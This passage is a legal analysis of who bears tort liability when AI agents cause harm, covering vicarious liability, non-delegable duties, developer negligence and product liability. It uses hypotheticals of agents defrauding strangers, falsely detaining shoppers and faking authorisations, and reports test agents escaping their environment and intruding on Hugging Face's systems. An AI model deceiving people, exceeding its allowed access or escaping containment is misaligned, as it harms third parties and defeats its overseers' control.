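Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one significant advantage, which is that it could compensate some victims whom negligence law leaves with nothing.

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding someone. The victim's loss is purely economic, and negligence law generally gives no remedy for such losses unless the parties had a special relationship. A developer that failed to test the agent for dishonesty might therefore owe the victim nothing. Ramakrishnan compares this with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying plausible things about the markets. Someone who invests on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, and existing doctrine treats the two cases alike.

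Detention raises the same difficulty. Ramakrishnan imagines a shop whose AI agent locks the doors, or directs robots to hold people, when it suspects shoplifting. The agent malfunctions and detains an innocent customer. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most common-law courts do not allow a claim for causing it carelessly. The customer may therefore have no claim against a developer that merely failed to test the agent properly.

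Under vicarious liability, the court would examine the agent's conduct, and the company behind the agent would have to pay if a human in its place would have committed fraud or false imprisonment. This assumes that software can have the intention those torts require. Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as people do, and warn that rules which depend on intention might therefore shield their use from liability. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. For compensating victims, Ramakrishnan's view is more workable, because a court can infer from a log that an agent made a false statement to obtain money.

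The concession concerns developers, but the case for holding the deployer liable is at least as strong. A shop would normally be liable if its human guard wrongly locked a customer in a back room, and it is hard to see why the customer should be worse off because the shop replaced the guard with software. The pharmacy chain could face a similar claim if its refill agent invented a doctor's authorisation so that an insurer would pay. The insurer would have lost only money, which section 411 does not cover. If a pharmacist had done the same to get the chain paid, the chain would probably be liable for her fraud.

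Ramakrishnan would still prefer to fill these gaps by extending negligence law. Vicarious liability applies only to a principal, and an outside testing firm or a supplier of bad training data could not plausibly be called the agent's principal. That is a fair criticism if the aim is one rule for the whole industry, but it is not a reason against holding the shop liable for harm caused by the agent that guards its doors.

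### Two employers and one agent

Huberman deliberately leaves open whether the "deployer" who pays should be the business that uses the machine or the company that supplies it. Employment law's borrowed-employee rule applies when one employer lends a worker to another and the worker injures someone. It assigns liability according to which employer could control the act that caused the injury.

The leading English case is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships. Under the contract, the driver was to count as the firm's employee. The driver negligently injured a man, and the House of Lords still held the board liable, because the firm could tell the driver what to lift and where to put it, but not how to work the crane.

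Applied literally, that reasoning favours the pharmacy chain. The chain tells its agent which refills to process, but the developer's training largely determines how the agent reads a prescription. If the agent turns 2.5 milligrams into 25 because of a weakness in the model, the developer resembles the harbour board. The resemblance is stronger if the developer hosts the model and can change it overnight. A licence clause making the chain responsible for the agent would not settle the developer's liability to the patient, just as the contract in *Mersey Docks* did not settle the board's liability to the injured man.

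Other facts support holding the chain responsible. It may have told the agent to treat small changes in dose as typing errors, or turned off a setting that sent unusual refills to a pharmacist. It may also have downloaded an open model and trained it further on its own computers, where the developer cannot access it. Ramakrishnan compares the developer in that situation to a charity that trains, but does not employ, a young person who later commits a tort while working for someone else.

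The analogy is imperfect even in the simple case. The firm in *Mersey Docks* could not block the crane driver's mistake before it injured someone, but a pharmacy chain can check the agent's output before any medicine leaves the counter. The chain controlled nearly every wrong dose if control means the power to block a mistake, but the developer usually had control if it means deciding how the agent works. The borrowed-employee rule developed for workers whom somebody could supervise on the spot, and it does not settle which kind of control should prevail when one company shapes the agent months in advance and the other supervises what it produces.

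Lior argues in a 2024 article that the principal should be whoever has the greatest ability to affect the agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a product's life, that will often be the developer. As agents become more common, Lior expects operators to exercise more of the control and so to be the principals more often. Where both companies have control, Lior would hold them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either.

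English courts have accepted something similar for human workers. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate carelessly damaged a sprinkler system and flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held two businesses vicariously liable for him because each was entitled to control what he was doing. In *Lipe*, the jury treated the truck driver as C.H. Robinson's borrowed employee but still assigned the carrier a share of the responsibility.

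Shared liability suits an agent that a developer hosts and a pharmacy chain configures, at least if a court accepts that the agent's conduct can count as a tort. A patient harmed by a missing decimal point could then recover the full amount from either company, without having to find out whether the developer's training or the chain's settings caused the error. Otherwise, she would have to identify which company was the agent's employer, using records that belong to the two companies she is suing.

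## Which duties stay with the deployer whatever it delegates?

Suppose the pharmacy chain chose its refill agent carefully, and the court holds that software cannot commit a tort. A patient harmed by a wrong dose then has no claim for negligent selection or vicarious liability. She can still win if the chain owed her a non-delegable duty.

A non-delegable duty requires a business to see that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), a case about an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, Lord Brandon said that an employer's reasonable belief that its delegate was competent is no defence. In a negligent selection claim, the same belief would usually be a complete defence.

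Vicarious liability can also make a careful business pay, but as Lady Hale explained in *Woodland*, a business liable under a non-delegable duty has broken its own duty. A hospital with such a duty is therefore liable whether it employs its nurse or gets her from an agency. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said in a 1995 case, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Woodland*, that a hospital can be liable for its staff's negligent acts even if the staff owed the patient no duty. That could help people harmed by software, which cannot owe anyone a duty.

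A non-delegable duty is normally a duty of care, not a guarantee of safety. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on one house cut into the wall shared with the house next door, and both houses partly collapsed. Lord Blackburn said that the owner who hired him had to ensure that the builder used reasonable skill and care, but not that the wall came to no harm.

### The American list

American courts work mainly from a list of situations. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* follows its general rule protecting hirers with more than a dozen sections of exceptions, and three groups matter most here:

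- **Peculiar or inherent danger (sections 416 and 427).** The hirer answers for the contractor's failure to take the special precautions that the work needs. The American Law Institute's comments give the example of hauling giant logs, which the contractor must anchor to the truck. Ordinary bad driving is not a peculiar risk, so the crash in *Alonzo* would probably fall outside this group.
- **Abnormally dangerous activities (section 427A).** The hirer is liable to the same extent as the contractor. For blasting with explosives, that can mean liability even if everybody was careful.
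- **Precautions required by statute or regulation (section 424).** A hirer that must provide a specific safeguard is liable if its contractor fails to provide it.

The California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a machine in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A driver's brakes failed because a garage had overhauled them badly, and she had no reason to suspect a fault. The court refused to make drivers strictly liable for their brakes, but it held her liable because state law required her to keep the brakes in good order and she could not pass that duty to the garage.

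The later *Restatement (Third) of Torts* keeps these groups but treats them as forms of vicarious liability. That could weaken the claim of a patient injured by an AI agent, since a court that follows the Restatement closely may look for a tort by the contractor.

### The five features in Woodland

English law has a comparable group of cases about hazards and public highways. Lord Sumption put those aside in *Woodland* and identified five features that the remaining cases share:

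1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection. Patients and children qualify, and prisoners and care home residents are likely to.
2. The two already had a relationship that placed the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care. From it, a court can infer a positive duty to protect the claimant, not just a duty to avoid causing harm.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself, through employees or through outsiders.
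4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, together with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
5. The delegate was negligent in performing that function, not in some collateral matter.

Under these limits, a council that only has to arrange and pay for school transport is not liable for a careless taxi driver. A hospital is also not liable for an outside laboratory's mistake with a tissue sample if the hospital was not treating the patient. Lord Sumption, who worried about "the exception eating up the rule", added that a high degree of risk is not enough to make a duty non-delegable, because ordinary negligence law already demands more care when the danger is greater.

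The UK Supreme Court has since applied the test strictly. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), a woman sued the council that had placed her as a child with abusive foster parents, although it had selected and supervised them with reasonable care. The trial judge found all five features but still refused to impose the duty, partly because of the cost to councils and the risk of discouraging fostering. The Supreme Court rejected the duty for a different reason. According to Evans (2017), in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council [2017] UKSC 60*, the council had to arrange and monitor the child's daily care, not provide it. She still won because four of the five justices held the council vicariously liable for the foster parents, a rule that someone harmed by software could not rely on.

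The result was the opposite in *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), where a patient sued the owner of a dental practice over NHS treatment by three self-employed dentists. According to the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Hughes v Rattan [2022] EWCA Civ 107* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner was not vicariously liable but owed the patient a non-delegable duty. Dental patients go home after their appointments, so a defendant can evidently owe this duty without having anything like a school's control over a child.

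The High Court of Australia went further in *AA*, a February 2026 decision that held the Catholic diocese of Maitland-Newcastle liable for a priest's sexual abuse of a 13-year-old boy in 1969. A majority overruled the court's 2003 decision that a delegate's intentional crime could not breach a non-delegable duty. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) quotes Justice Edelman, who expected a significant effect on any organisation that assumes responsibility for another's person or property. An Australian pharmacy might therefore be unable to argue that its duty covers an agent's accidental errors but not the agent's false record of a safety check.

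Kennedys' *Scope of Non-Delegable Duties of Care Refined* reports that the court cut the damages from $636,480 to $335,960 because the diocese's liability was personal rather than vicarious, and therefore subject to a statutory cap.

### What the UK statement added

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's consultation draft of January 2026 discussed vicarious liability but left out non-delegable duties. The final statement in July added a discussion of them, which Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) calls one of the statement's most important additions. The Taskforce mentions hospitals, employers and those whose operations endanger people on the highway as owing such duties.

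Its main AI example is an NHS trust that cannot blame an outside developer for a defective diagnostic tool. The Taskforce's reason is that diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has taken responsibility for providing (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). This reasoning applies the fourth *Woodland* feature to software. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

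The addition matters because it gives some victims a claim against a careful deployer without treating the software as an employee. But its reach is limited. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes non-delegable duties as rare, and the example concerns a hospital, where the duty is easiest to establish.

### What counts as a breach by software

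The cases assume that the delegate is a person who can be careful or careless. In *AA*, the leading judgment defined a delegate as "a person performing for the duty-holder a function" within the duty. Lander & Rogers' *Non-delegable duty expanded* explains that the judgment also said the duty-holder is liable only if it or its delegate failed to take reasonable care. If a court applied those words literally to an AI agent, the agent's mistake could not be a breach.

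One solution is to look for carelessness by the developer, which is a legal person. If its engineers ignored a known weakness in reading decimal points, the chain would be in breach just as the driver in *Maloney* was. The number of suppliers involved need not matter. The council in *Woodland* had delegated swimming lessons to a contractor and, through her, to the teacher. The patient could likewise rely on carelessness by the firm that built the agent or the firm that trained the underlying model.

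But she would have to prove that carelessness, and Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. She would also have to show that the developer was a delegate, not just the supplier of a tool. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a chip of metal from a negligently made tool injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result in the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, but only for employees, so the Act does not help a pharmacy's customers.

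Tools and delegates will sometimes be hard to tell apart. A calculator that a pharmacist uses to work out doses is a tool, while an agent that approves refills on its own is a delegate, because it does work the pharmacist would otherwise do. The Taskforce's hospital example suggests that using even a diagnostic tool can count as delegation, although no court has confirmed this.

A court could instead treat any defect in the software as a breach. Some summaries of the Taskforce's statement come close to this by saying that a trust is responsible for a "fault" or "defect" in the tool. Victims would find the rule simple. But a product can be defective even when everyone took reasonable care, so the rule would go beyond Lord Blackburn's account of the duty and beyond *AA*.

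It would be better for the court to judge the work itself, by asking whether a competent pharmacist handling the same refill would have sent out that dose. This is close to Huberman's test for vicarious liability, but it relies less on a fiction because the court does not have to find that the software committed a tort. In *Woodland*, Lady Hale described the duty as one to see that "whoever performed" it did so without fault. She was not thinking of software, but her reasoning concerns what the patient was entitled to receive. Sending out a tenfold overdose would therefore be a breach however careful the developer had been, but failing to catch a doctor's plausible error would not be if a competent pharmacist would also have missed it.

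The choice of test would decide who is liable when a clinician reasonably relies on an AI tool whose output is wrong, a difficult case that Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no breach, leaving the patient to consider a claim against the developer or supplier. That is a good defence for the clinician, but it should not be enough for a hospital whose duty covers the diagnosis itself. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour on the scan, the patient did not receive a careful diagnosis, even though nobody at the hospital was careless.

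### Hospitals, pharmacies, plants and offices

Hospital diagnosis is the clearest example of a duty that stays with the deployer. The patient is vulnerable, is already in the hospital's care, and has no say in whether a radiologist or a program reads the scan. A hospital that only processes scans for another hospital's patients might not keep this duty, because it may not have taken them into its care.

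Dispensing is less certain, but a court would probably impose the duty, particularly where the chain keeps a patient's records and manages repeat prescriptions. The patient relies on the pharmacy for a safe dose and cannot control how it fills the prescription. Lord Sumption emphasised control over the claimant, and a pharmacy has almost none over somebody who collects a packet and leaves. *Hughes v Rattan* weakens that objection, and Bevan Brittan expects the decision to matter to other healthcare providers (*Hughes v Rattan*, 2022). The duty should not extend to a courier who knocks the patient over while delivering the medicine, since that would be collateral to the dispensing. In the United States, the patient might have a simpler argument. If a state's rules require a licensed pharmacist to check every filled prescription, and the chain lets an agent do it instead, the chain has not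 provided the required safeguard.

At a hazardous plant, the danger of the activity can create a duty that the operator keeps after delegating the work, even if it had no earlier relationship with the people harmed. Suppose an AI agent controls the valves at a chemical works and releases toxic gas over a nearby town. An American court could treat the work as inherently dangerous. If it also found the activity abnormally dangerous, the operator could be liable without proof of anyone's carelessness, and the court would not need to define carelessness for a machine. English courts recognise a duty for "extra-hazardous" operations, though Lord Sumption thought many of those cases rest on arbitrary distinctions. The plant's own workers have a firmer claim, because their employer must provide a safe system of work whether a person or an AI agent runs it.

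Routine office work normally falls outside all these categories. An agent that sends invoices or schedules meetings does nothing especially dangerous, and the people it deals with are not in the company's care. But the task's function matters more than how ordinary it looks. If a hospital's scheduling agent deletes a cancer patient's follow-up appointment, that is arguably a failure in her treatment.

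### Whether to extend the duty to all AI agents

The best argument for a wider duty is that businesses should not reduce their liability by replacing people with software, which is Huberman's argument for the employer's rule. Lady Hale imagined three girls injured in badly run swimming lessons. One goes to a fee-paying school, one to a school that employs its own swimming teachers, and one to a state-funded school that uses a contractor. She thought an ordinary person would be puzzled if only the third could not sue her school. Similarly, three patients of a pharmacy chain could receive the same tenfold overdose, one from an employed pharmacist, one from a self-employed pharmacist and one from an AI agent. The first has a claim against the chain in vicarious liability. If the chain owes its patients a non-delegable duty, the second has a claim too, and it is hard to see why the third should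 not.

A wider duty would also give victims more certainty. In *Burger v Risk Solutions BG Ltd* (2026), two door supervisors dislocated a man's hip while restraining him outside a Wetherspoon pub. Their employer, a security contractor, went into liquidation and no longer exists. The trial judge ordered the pub company to pay £69,775.50, but a High Court judge reversed that decision. Hill Dickinson's *Vicarious liability* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal agreed that the company was not vicariously liable. If the company had owed the man a non-delegable duty, he would still have had a solvent defendant after the contractor's liquidation.

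These arguments support applying the existing non-delegable duties to software more strongly than they support a new duty covering every AI agent. A new duty of that kind would make a business liable for its invoicing agent's mistake but not for the same mistake by a freelance bookkeeper. The business would be liable if an employee made the mistake, but vicarious liability addresses that comparison more directly. Non-delegable duties depend on what the defendant undertook to do for the claimant, or on an unusual danger, and using AI does not by itself establish either.

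Opponents can also object that a wider duty would in effect be strict liability. The High Court of Australia denied that the duty in *AA* was strict, yet Lander & Rogers calls the result "quasi-strict". That description is reasonable from the deployer's point of view, because the deployer may have to pay after doing everything right. But the same is true of every employer, so the objection is much more serious if the court also stops asking whether the work fell below a proper standard.

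The meaning of breach also determines whether the duty would discourage agents that are safer than people. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 20 tumours in every 10,000 scans, and a competent colleague would have spotted eight of them. An AI tool misses only ten, of which a competent radiologist would have spotted three. If every tumour the tool misses counts as a defect, the hospital pays for ten patients when the tool reads the scans and eight when people do, so it would pay less in damages by keeping the radiologists, even though they miss more tumours. If the court holds both to the standard of a competent radiologist, the tool reduces successful claims from eight to three.

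Courts should be cautious about assuming that liability will deter useful work. In *Armes*, the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* notes, the Supreme Court saw no evidence that vicarious liability would discourage councils from using foster parents. The risk of deterrence may be greater with AI, because a hospital can keep its radiologists more easily than a council can do without foster families. But if the hospital is liable for the same kinds of mistake whether a radiologist or an AI reads the scan, damages give it no reason to reject the safer tool.

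## What does the developer answer for itself?

When a careful hirer escapes liability for a human contractor, the victim can usually still sue the contractor. In *Alonzo*, Braaten Farms could still owe damages as the driver's employer, even though Menholt Farms had won. A patient injured by a carefully chosen AI refill agent has no such contractor to sue. The developer is the obvious substitute, because it is a legal person and often has far more money than a small trucking business.

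But the patient would have to prove more against the developer than Pedro Alonzo would have against Braaten Farms. He needed to show that Lopez drove carelessly, and a truck on the wrong side of the road is good evidence of that. Unless a court makes the developer vicariously liable for its software, the patient must show that the developer's engineers or managers were careless in making, testing or selling it. They may have done that work years earlier, and their company holds the records. Much of the legal writing on developers is about how much easier courts should make her case.

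### Carelessness in training, testing and release

Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. According to Herbosch, courts typically recognise that software developers have a duty to develop reliable software and a duty to give users adequate instructions for relying on it.

The developer of a refill agent could breach these duties if it trained the model on badly transcribed prescriptions, didn't test how it handles decimal points, released it despite poor results, or ignored reports of wrong doses after release. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model computed the dose, because the claim concerns what the developer's staff did.

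A developer can also be careless about who obtains its model. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse. By the same reasoning, a developer that stored a dangerous model carelessly could be liable for harm a thief caused with it.

Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose the agent sends out ten tenfold overdoses in every million refills, and proper testing would have led the developer to cut that to six. Four of the ten patients were injured because the developer skipped the tests, but nobody can tell which four. Each patient can show only a 40 percent chance that the developer's carelessness caused her injury, and all ten would lose under the normal rule that claimants must show more than 50 percent.

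Herbosch would borrow a solution from medical malpractice, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In the simplest version, each of the ten would receive 40 percent of her damages, and the developer would pay for about four injuries in total.

Ramakrishnan thinks judges already relax the rule when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved him, yet a federal appeals court held the defendant liable for full damages. A patient could cite such cases, but a judge might not follow them.

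### What the developer could have foreseen

In many American states, a developer can argue at three points that it could not have foreseen the harm. The judge may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed the victim a duty. The jury then considers it when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, and again when deciding whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness.

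The argument is weakest on reasonable care, because the jury looks at the risk the defendant created, not the exact injury. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Cecil Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the main obstacle is the duty stage, particularly in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each case. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent gives a heart patient too low a priority for surgery and he dies. The developer says nobody could have anticipated how its planning algorithms would interact with that hospital's data. If the judge agrees, the case ends before a jury hears how the developer tested the agent.

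Abungu would have the judge ask more broadly whether someone suffered personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. If so, the developer owed a duty. It could still persuade the jury that it had been careful or that the injury was too remote. States such as Oregon, which in effect presume a duty, would not need to change their law. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let judges override the presumption on policy grounds. Abungu would limit that power to extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.

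The justification is that developers choose to build opaque systems, favouring accuracy and efficiency over interpretability, so they should bear the risk of surprises. Critics of removing foreseeability from the duty question reply that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter to the jury, and that removing it from the duty question might encourage developers to build more transparent models.

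The claim that opacity is a choice is only partly convincing, since a more transparent model may not be able to do the same work. But the proposal does not really depend on that claim, because the general risk of mistakes is foreseeable whatever the reason for the opacity.

The pharmacy patient would gain less from this reform than the heart patient's family. A developer that sells an agent for dispensing medicine can hardly deny that a wrong dose might injure someone, so the patient could probably establish a duty without the reform. She needs more help proving what the developer did wrong and that it caused her injury.

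### Ramakrishnan's two changes to negligence law

Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence as the main rule for developers but change it in two ways. One is a wider duty of care. Developers would have to take care not to release an agent that does something, such as defrauding a stranger or wrongly detaining a shopper, that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it.

The duty would cover some emotional harm as well as financial loss. For example, a developer that carelessly released a chatbot prone to sexually harassing children could owe damages for a child's severe distress. But Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, because users might then sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to. A general duty not to enable fraud would also go too far, since a programming teacher could be sued whenever a student used those skills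 to commit fraud.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) provides some precedent for the narrower duty. New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. The court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known, from his past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. A developer whose model has deceived people in tests is in a similar position. Ramakrishnan adds that the developer is more closely connected to the fraud than an employer is, because the developer made the agent.

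The wider duty keeps part of the fiction that Ramakrishnan criticises in vicarious liability, since a court still has to ask whether software did something equivalent to fraud. But the consequences are milder, because a developer that tested its agent properly would not have to pay.

The other change is a malfunction rule. Judges already allow juries to infer carelessness from some accidents that don't ordinarily happen without it, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Ramakrishnan would let a victim get a case to the jury by proving that a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, or as a breach of a clear expectation of safety. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version,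 the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

Such victims could probably find evidence of carelessness anyway, but the search costs money and reduces what they can expect from a settlement. They may also struggle to find expert witnesses, because many people who understand the most advanced models work or have worked for the developers, and some may still own shares in them. Independent testers depend on the developers for access to the models.

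One objection is that victims who can win without investigating the developer may not investigate it, so the public would learn less about what went wrong. Ramakrishnan replies that victims can still win larger awards by proving serious misconduct. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI rushed the product to market over the objections of safety researchers. In its defence, OpenAI points to an existing mental illness.

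The rule would help the pharmacy patient if the agent had turned a clearly written 2.5 milligrams into 25. It would probably not help her if the agent had missed a subtle drug interaction that pharmacists also tend to miss. Even an obvious malfunction doesn't show who was careless, because the developer may have trained the agent badly or the chain may have switched off a safeguard. A court should therefore require some evidence that the fault lay in the model before it lets the jury infer that the developer was careless.

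### Herbosch's stricter rule for developers

Herbosch thinks a negligence standard is too lenient on developers. He would make them strictly liable for harm their agents cause, with two limits. A developer would not be liable if the harm resulted from the deployer's informed and voluntary decision. Its liability would also be reduced if the agent greatly benefited people who do not pay for it, as a self-driving car does when it makes the roads safer for everyone. Compulsory insurance or public subsidies would then cover part of the loss, so that victims would not have to bear it.

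Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, judged by what they knew about the agent. A doctor who fully understands the limits of a simple classification tool would face something close to strict liability for relying on it. The owner of a self-driving car, who cannot anticipate the many ways it might fail, would face a more lenient standard.

This would give the developer a good reason to be candid. If it tells the pharmacy chain that its agent misreads one in 2,000 handwritten notes, and the chain uses the agent on handwritten notes without any checks, it seems fair for the chain to pay.

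The weakness is that warning about a failure is easier than fixing it. A developer could publish 200 pages of known failures and argue that every customer had accepted them. Herbosch sees a related danger, that developers might design systems to highlight the deployer's negligence instead of preventing harm. Courts could reduce this danger by giving weight only to warnings that the deployer could realistically act on. For example, the chain can act on a warning about handwritten notes by keeping them away from the agent, but it can do little with a warning that the agent "may occasionally make mistakes".

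### When a model is a product

American law already imposes some strict liability on developers if their models are products. That liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. A flaw in the whole product line is usually a design defect, and courts often judge those by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to a negligence test.

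Herbosch would classify inadequate training, including poor training data, as a manufacturing defect, so that strict liability would apply more often. Ramakrishnan notes that courts generally reserve that category for flaws in a particular item. Ramakrishnan has the better argument under existing doctrine, because every copy of a model normally has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and so the same flaws. Herbosch's approach would be strongest where a developer trained a model on a corrupted batch of data, contrary to its own plans.

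American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A Missouri appeal court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In lawsuits over social media addiction, a federal judge in California treated some features of the platforms as products. A state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed.

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and held that the app was a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. According to Ramakrishnan, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones. No jury decided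 whether the app was defective, and other courts are free to reject the trial judge's ruling.

Even after a favourable ruling on that point, product liability would not normally cover pure economic loss. Herbosch adds that an AI system looks more like a service when the developer runs it and charges for the output. A refill agent on the developer's own servers might therefore fall outside the rule, although the developer has more control over it than over a program it sells outright.

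Product liability can also direct a jury to the wrong question. California's standard instruction on design defects tells jurors to consider a safer alternative design. But if the developer's staff overlooked signs that a customer was misusing a model, the model itself may not be defective. Ramakrishnan prefers the negligence question of whether the developer took reasonable care overall. That is a good reason to keep negligence claims available, though an obvious design flaw could still support a product claim.

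### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has resolved several of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, and its recitals mention AI systems and software used through the cloud. A developer therefore cannot avoid the directive by supplying its agent as an online service.

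The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court must presume a defect if the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. This presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, but it leads to strict liability instead of a jury's decision about negligence. The court can also order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

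Developers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. If an update made the refill agent misread decimals, the developer could not defend itself by proving that the original version had worked.

The directive compensates individuals, not companies. It covers death, personal injury, some property damage and some loss of data, but not pure economic loss. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of opaque models will probably rely on that defence, though it should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem.

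England is outside the EU and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. A patient in Paris may therefore have a much simpler claim against the developer than a patient in London with the same injury.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. After that, they can't recall the model, correct every copy or monitor how people use it. Their liability therefore depends mainly on what they did before release.

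Ramakrishnan explains that American product liability probably depends on why the developer released the weights. If the developer hoped to attract customers to its other products, a court might treat the release as commercial distribution. If it had no commercial motive, product liability would almost certainly not apply. Extending product liability to every release could make the wrong people liable, because the rule generally covers everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put the model into a free app might then have to pay for the model's defects.

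The EU directive similarly excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and sells it, an injured person can claim against that company but not against the software's original developer.

Negligence law can apply whatever the developer's motive. A developer that knows it cannot recall a model has good reason to test it more thoroughly before release. But Ramakrishnan points out that a court should also weigh the benefits of openness. Independent researchers can study an open model, and a model that helps criminals attack computer systems may help many more people defend them.

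Suppose the pharmacy chain downloads an open model, trains it further on its own records, and uses it for refills. If the chain's training introduced the errors, the developer should not be liable for them. The source of the errors is in one respect easier to prove than with a closed model, because the patient's expert can download the original and run it on the same prescription. If the original reads 2.5 milligrams correctly and the chain's version does not, the chain's training is the likely cause.

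### When the developer is its own deployer

When a developer tests an agent internally, it is also the deployer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had selected or supervised those agents. OpenAI had not sold or distributed them, so product liability would not normally apply.

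A negligence claim would avoid that problem, since a company must take reasonable care in its own tests. But an intrusion that damages nothing may still force the victim to spend a great deal on investigation and security. Ramakrishnan writes that American tort law does not currently offer redress for such an intrusion, and suggests that courts could base a new duty on the federal computer hacking statute.

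The lawsuit that followed relies on a state hacking statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the legal charity Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them to be accessed. It also cites AB 316, a California law that bars companies from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

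The charity also argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The hacking claim is that OpenAI itself broke the law, although the quoted argument sounds like respondeat superior. Even with AB 316, the charity must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports what may therefore be the most important allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Proof of that would also greatly strengthen a negligence claim, although negligence does not require actual knowledge. It would be enough to show that a reasonable developer would have contained the agents better.

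Hugging Face would be the natural claimant in negligence, because the agents entered its systems. But its chief executive is not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He has asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources and for complete records of what the models did. Those records could show whether OpenAI had warning signs before the intrusion. Without them, a future victim of a similar failure would have to sue to find out.

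## Which allocation best rewards investment in alignment and testing?

OpenAI controlled spending on both alignment (making a model behave as intended) and checking and containing the model when it tested its own agents, but when a pharmacy chain buys a refill agent, the developer controls the alignment budget and the chain controls the testing budget. Each company is likely to spend more on safety only if doing so saves it money, so a good liability rule makes each company's savings match the harm its spending prevents.

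### A worked example

Suppose a serious dosing accident costs $1 million, and a chain that uses the agent without special precautions has a 10 percent chance of one each year. The developer can do extra alignment work for $26,000 a year, and the chain can test the agent thoroughly for $15,000. In this invented example, each precaution helps, but neither makes the other unnecessary.

| Precautions | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
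|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Alignment only | 5% | $50,000 | $26,000 | $76,000 |
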